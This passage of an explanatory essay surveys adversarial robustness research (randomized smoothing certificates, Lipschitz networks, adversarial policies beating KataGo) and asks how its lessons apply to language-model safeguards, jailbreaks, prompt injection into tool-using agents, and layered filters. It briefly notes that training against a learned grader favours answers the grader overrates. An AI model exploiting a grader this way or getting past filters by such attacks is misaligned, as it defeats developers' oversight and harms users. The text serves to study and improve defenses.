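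The proof works because a small change to the input barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues considered every base classifier that labels 90% of the original noisy copies "cat" and worked out which would lose the most "cat" votes from a given shift. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its "cat" share drops to about 68% for a shift of 0.4 and to 50% at 0.64, where the majority can change. Any other classifier with the same original vote does at least as well. The bound is tight, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

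Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates them. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large, and it took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. Their best classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5.

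### Robustness from ready-made parts

The base classifier has to recognize very noisy pictures, which ordinary classifiers do badly. Earlier groups trained special classifiers on noisy pictures, or trained a denoiser to clean up the pictures first. In the 2022 paper that Rice co-wrote, Carlini and colleagues observed that good denoisers already existed in the form of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise and are trained to predict the clean picture behind a noisy one.

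Their method adds noise to the picture, runs the diffusion model once at the matching noise level, and gives the result to an off-the-shelf classifier. It repeats this thousands of times and then applies the formula above. Running the model once gives a blurrier but more faithful picture than the usual procedure of many small denoising steps, which sometimes invents details that belong to another class.

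On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 71.1%, 14 points above the best earlier result, and neither model needed further training. Part of the gain may come from data, since the classifier was trained on more images than the earlier methods used. The group did test this on CIFAR-10, where using a classifier trained only on that dataset lowered certified accuracy at 0.5 from 63.0% to 55.7%. The best earlier method without extra data reached 60.4%. Briefly training the classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%. The approach therefore works without extra data, but it isn't entirely "off-the-shelf" in that case because the classifier needs this added training.

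At a radius of 3, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 13.1%, about 10 points behind the best earlier method (the paper's text gives the gap as 7, but its table shows 10). Much of the difficulty comes from the formula. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies of a picture get the same label, the method can certify a radius of at most about 3.2σ at Cohen's level of confidence. A radius of 3 therefore requires a σ of about 1.0, and with that much noise the classifier's accuracy on unattacked pictures is 60.0%. A picture also counts as certified at that radius only if more than 99.8% of its noisy copies get the correct label.

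### What the certificate leaves out

Smoothing gives a statistical guarantee, so at a failure rate of 0.1% per picture, a test on 1,000 pictures could include one false certificate on average. Computing time is a bigger problem. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 pictures per second on a data-center processor, so the 100,000 runs behind one certificate took about two minutes. Predicting without certifying takes much less computation, but with only 100 copies of each picture, Cohen's ImageNet classifier gave no answer 12% of the time. An attacker can also cause this with an alteration just inside the certified radius.

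The guarantee covers only ℓ2 changes, and its radii are small for large pictures. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture, shifts each value by only a third of one brightness level out of 255. The 71.1% therefore implies very little about robustness to a maximum-norm attack at 4/255. Dropping the noise and the voting to save time also removes the guarantee.

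A wrong answer can also be certified, because a certificate shows only that the answer stays the same for nearby inputs. Certified accuracy on a test set excludes wrong answers because the labels are known, but a deployed system has no labels to check against. In 2020 Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein used this to create "spoofed" certificates. They altered pictures by far more than the certified radius, but smoothly enough to look natural, until the classifier gave a wrong label with a large certified radius. The certificates were mathematically valid, but each covered only the area around the altered picture, which didn't include the original.

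### Newer certificates

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) improved the method of Carlini and colleagues in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The denoised pictures differ slightly from the clean ones that the classifier learned from, so the team trained the classifier on the noise that makes this difference most harmful. They report the best certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under the ℓ2 threat model.

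The main alternative limits how fast a network's output can change. K is a Lipschitz constant of the network if altering the input changes its two-class score by at most K times the length of the alteration. With K = 1, a score of 0.6 cannot change sign for any alteration shorter than 0.6. This guarantee has no sampling error, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that it requires only one run of the model.

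Finding a small enough K is the hard part. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers gives a valid bound, but ten layers that can each double a change give K = 1,024, which cuts the radius in the example to less than 0.001. *LipNeXt*, by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), keeps K at 1 by using layers that preserve lengths. It has one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this type had 32 million or fewer. On ImageNet, it improves certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks. Its certificates don't require thousands of runs or carry a chance of being false, but they too cover only ℓ2 alterations, and the certified answer can be wrong.

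## Whether the lessons carry over to AI safety

Small pictures with a fixed radius are a long way from the systems that AI safety researchers worry about. Applying Rice's results to those systems takes an argument that Rice and co-authors did not make themselves. It has three premises:

1. Some safety measures depend on learned components that must behave well on inputs chosen to defeat them.
2. A measured robustness figure is only as good as the attack behind it and the baseline beside it.
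3. Image classifiers with a fixed radius are an easier case than language models and agents, whose threat models are hard to state.

If all three lessons hold, a reported robustness figure cannot support a safety claim on its own. For images, there is good evidence that the choice of attack and baseline matters this much. Most of TRADES's apparent lead came from early stopping, and a network with catastrophic overfitting still resists the attack it was trained on. This evidence doesn't show whether anything similar happens outside image classification.

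### Safeguards that someone can search for weaknesses

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the use of machine learning against wider risks such as cyberattacks. One of its examples shows that monitoring can depend on robustness. If a neural network is used to detect intruders or malware, an attacker who learns to fool the network can get past the safeguard. The same is true of the filters that AI companies put around chatbots.

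Training can find a model's weaknesses without a human attacker. When developers train a language model to get high scores from a learned grader, training favors any answer that the grader overrates. This is probably the closest link between robustness and alignment, though none of Rice's experiments involve it.

Adversarial training is also a common defense for language models. Developers write or generate requests meant to bring out harmful answers, then train the model to refuse them. Nearly all state-of-the-art models now get this training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although progress on worst-case robustness has been slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it "a standard but flawed defense." *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalog of hazards in general-purpose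 AI, lists robust overfitting and describes the same decline in robustness after a cut in the learning rate that Rice's group found in image classifiers.

Tiny pixel changes are not a realistic threat, so a CIFAR-10 score is almost no evidence about the safety of a chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues advised researchers not to concentrate too heavily on small changes, and gave two examples of attackers who are not limited to them. A malware author has no reason to keep the program close to a harmless one, and someone trying to get a copyrighted picture past a detector can rotate it. The lesson about measurement still applies. Researchers overrated many defenses against small pixel changes for years, even though everyone can agree on what counts as a successful attack, and the same mistake is easier to make when the problem is less clearly defined.

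### Defended Go programs that lost again

The board game Go is a useful intermediate case. The rules limit what an attacker can do, a win is unambiguous, and the best programs are far stronger than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, nevertheless trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, running at superhuman settings. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by leading it to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe.

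In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses by training new adversaries against each defended program. These adversaries could query the program's network without limit but could not see its weights.

KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defense, adding positions from the attack to the training games. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program, using only 8% of the computation spent on the defense, and the adversary won 92% of its games. Another new adversary won 91% of its games by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more before each move.

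For the second defense, the team alternated between training adversaries and training the defender for nine rounds. The defender quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against more than 95% of the time. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, then won 81% of its games. The defense did help, because the fresh adversary's win rate fell to 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. But the last adversary from the nine rounds, which had used 26% of the defender's computation, still won 42% of the time against a defender that searched far more.

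The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design had caused the vulnerability. A retrained adversary beat the new program in 78% of games.

The first defense would have appeared perfectly robust if tested only against the original adversary. The gap is much larger than for early-stopped PGD training on images, where AutoAttack lowered the reported score by less than five points. This is probably because PGD searches the small region around an image fairly thoroughly, while a Go adversary can choose from a vast number of move sequences and the defender has trained on only a few kinds.

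Despite the Go results, defense might still work. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster ways to generate varied attacks might make a robust Go program possible.

### Does robust overfitting recur in language models?

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text and usually add adversarial training near the end. Rice's group instead trained image classifiers adversarially from scratch, with 200 passes over the same pictures. The decline they found may therefore not occur in language models, and the available evidence suggests that it doesn't. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), further rounds of adversarial training kept improving robustness, until attacks succeeded less than 5% of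 the time on models of every size tested. The gains held against a stronger version of the training attack and against a different automated attack. In one test, an attack using a millionth of the pretraining computation succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it.

This fits the later image results, in which robust overfitting disappeared once networks had enough training data. Warnings to language-model developers should therefore not present robust overfitting as an established problem in language models.

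Narrow robustness is a better-supported worry. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that gains from adversarial training are often specific to the attack used, so a model trained to withstand swapped synonyms may still fail when someone rephrases the whole sentence. Rice's group detected robust overfitting by testing on new images under the same attack. For a language model, it is more important to hold back entire kinds of attack from training, because a new prompt that uses a familiar kind of attack is an easy test.

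### Why language models are harder to test

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field is worse off with language models than it was with images. Carlini and Tramèr, who were joint first authors on the 2022 certification paper, also co-wrote this one.

They argue in part from the radius, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. Image attacks need this limit because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, "dog" becomes the correct label. But instructions for building a weapon are unacceptable whatever the input was, so researchers have no natural reason to limit what the attacker may write. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model. Without a limit, researchers have no common task for comparing two defenses.

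Judging whether an attack has worked is also hard. Researchers often ask a second language model whether an answer is harmful. Many of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is useless. If a defense contains a filter similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. A model that refuses everything would also score perfectly, so a fair test has to measure usefulness too, much as image researchers report clean accuracy.

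Finally, automated search for attacks works less well on language models than on image classifiers. Gradients guide an image attack efficiently because pixels can change by small amounts, but words are discrete. Rando and colleagues reported that people still found stronger attacks on language models than automated methods did. Automated attacks have become more effective since then. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both human experts and attack algorithms could consistently get past the safeguards of frontier systems by August 2026. Still, a failed attack on a language model is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack on an image.

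Rando and colleagues consider the opposite view, that language models are easier to defend. An image classifier must label pictures of guacamole as guacamole without giving that label to pictures of cats, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so it is difficult even to define which outputs the chatbot must avoid. This is a convincing argument that defenses are harder to test for language models, but it doesn't show that they must be harder to build.

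Agents that use tools are a mixed case. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. It can be clear that an attack has succeeded, for example if the agent sends an email its user never asked for. But the range of possible attacks is still open-ended, and an attack may take many steps.

### Can layers make up for a weak model?

AI companies use several layers of safeguards, a strategy called defense in depth, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it. Each layer has flaws, but another layer may catch what one misses, so on this view the model itself doesn't have to be robust as long as the whole system is.

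If a model and two filters each fail to stop 10% of attacks, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But attackers look for inputs that defeat every layer at once, and if the same rewording fools the model and both filters, the share that gets through could be close to 10%. The filters are usually learned models too, with weaknesses of their own.

Layered safeguards do help in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that developers' efforts have significantly increased the work needed to get around safeguards. But the research institute FAR.AI found in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that robustness varies substantially between providers and between areas of misuse. Rando and colleagues add that complicated systems whose details companies keep secret are harder for outsiders to test rigorously.

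The number of attempts also matters, because a developer could truthfully publish very different attack success rates for the same system depending on how many tries the attacker gets. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries could still carry out prompt injections about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7%, and the chance of at least one success in 50 tries would be 97%.

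So with these layers, the whole system has to be robust rather than the model alone, but evaluators still need to attack that system as a determined opponent would.

### Is the worst case the right target?

Perhaps worst-case robustness asks too much. A system that fails on one input in a trillion may be good enough, and adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Rice and colleagues took up this question in *Robustness between the worst and average case*. They suggested that people probably want something between robustness to random alterations and robustness to the worst one, and they proposed a single scale that contains both:

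robust loss at level q = ( average over δ of ℓ( f(x + δ), y )^q )^(1/q)

The formula averages over alterations δ drawn from some distribution, for example uniformly within the radius. At q = 1, it gives the ordinary average loss. Raising the losses to a higher power gives the large ones more weight, and as q goes to infinity the result approaches the largest loss.

Suppose the loss is 10 on 1% of alterations and 0 on the rest. At q = 1 the result is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1. At q = 2 it is the square root of 0.01 × 100, which is 1. At q = 10 it is about 6.3, and it approaches 10 as q grows. The same classifier can therefore look nearly harmless or very bad, depending on q.

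The formula is hard to compute for a real network because high losses are rare. In the example, 50 random alterations would miss the bad 1% about 60% of the time. Rice and colleagues therefore used gradients to draw samples increasingly biased toward high loss, and took the geometric mean of the losses. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at q = 1,000, the usual random sampling gave an estimate of 1.216 and their method gave 4.991. The higher estimate is closer to the truth, because poor sampling tends to miss the highest losses and so gives too low a figure.

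They compared this ordinary network with a PGD-trained one at a radius of 0.03, close to 8/255. The last column is the loss under a PGD attack:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The ordinary network is better on average, but the PGD-trained one is already better at q = 10, so which network is "more robust" depends on how much weight rare failures deserve. The scale is harder to use for training because each update needs many samples, and Rice and colleagues had only limited success with it on CIFAR-10. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, also objected that a value of q has no clear practical meaning. They preferred to test whether a classifier is right on a stated share of random alterations,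 such as 99%.

On CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 88.55% of the test pictures under at least 99% of random alterations, compared with 82.32% for the PGD-trained network. But under a PGD attack, their network's accuracy was 0.71%, compared with 47.07% for the PGD-trained network.

The collapse happens because an attacker searches for alterations that cause errors instead of drawing them at random. If 1% of alterations cause an error, even random guessing finds one within 300 tries about 95% of the time, and an attack that follows the gradient can find much rarer ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that if any distribution of alterations is allowed, the lowest possible probabilistic robustness equals worst-case robustness, because one allowed distribution puts all its weight on the worst alteration.

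Average-case measures are still reasonable for faults that nobody is looking for, such as noise from a camera sensor. But *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models and found that adversarial training usually protects against random noise too, while training on noise gives almost no protection against attacks. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, a PGD-trained network kept 99.63% of its correct answers under random noise and had 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network trained on noise kept 99.12% of its correct answers under random noise but had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 94.17%, about ten points higher than the PGD-trained network's. A third network, trained with a method like Robey's, scored 33.45% under 20-step PGD and 0% under AutoAttack, so the weaker attack again gave a badly misleading result.

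Developers of safeguards against deliberate misuse should target the worst case that an attacker has the means to cause. They may decide to accept some failures, but should base that decision on what a capable attacker can find, because random testing will make failures look rarer than they are in use.

### Certificates for language models

A certificate would prove that a defense works against the attacks it covers, but nothing comparable to the certificates for image models exists for open-ended attacks on language models. Rando and colleagues see little hope of building principled defenses while nobody can formally define the harm or limit what the attacker can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that formal verification is rarely used in production systems.

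Narrower proofs are possible. Suppose an attacker may add at most 20 words to the end of a harmful request. A filter can check the request as it arrives, then with the last word removed, then with the last two removed, and so on up to 20, and flag the request if any version looks harmful. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter would flag the original, it is certain to flag the altered one. Aounon Kumar and colleagues published a defense of this kind in 2023. The guarantee doesn't cover rephrased requests or harmful requests that the filter would miss even without the added words. Checking 21 versions also creates more chances for a false alarm.

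Publishing a certificate may even help an attacker. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* lists the risk that someone who knows the certified region can aim attacks just outside it.

### Practices that transfer

Many of the practices that made the image results trustworthy don't require pixels or a perturbation radius. A team that proposes a new safeguard can tune the old one just as carefully before comparing them. It can choose its final model and filter settings using one set of attacks and report results on another. It can also give testers full knowledge of the defense and enough time to design attacks against it.

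Stating the threat model takes more work for a language model than for an image classifier. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) noted that the harm, and how an attacker would cause it, depend on the application. For a chatbot, a useful statement would cover what the attacker can see and change, how many attempts are allowed, who or what judges success, and how often the system refuses harmless requests. It should also name the exact version tested, because companies often update their models without announcing it.

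The Go study offers a partial substitute for the radius. Tseng and colleagues reported how much computation each successful attack needed as a share of what the defender had used. This share can be used to compare two defenses even when nobody can list all the possible attacks. It is only an upper limit on what breaking the defense requires, because a better attacker may need less computation.
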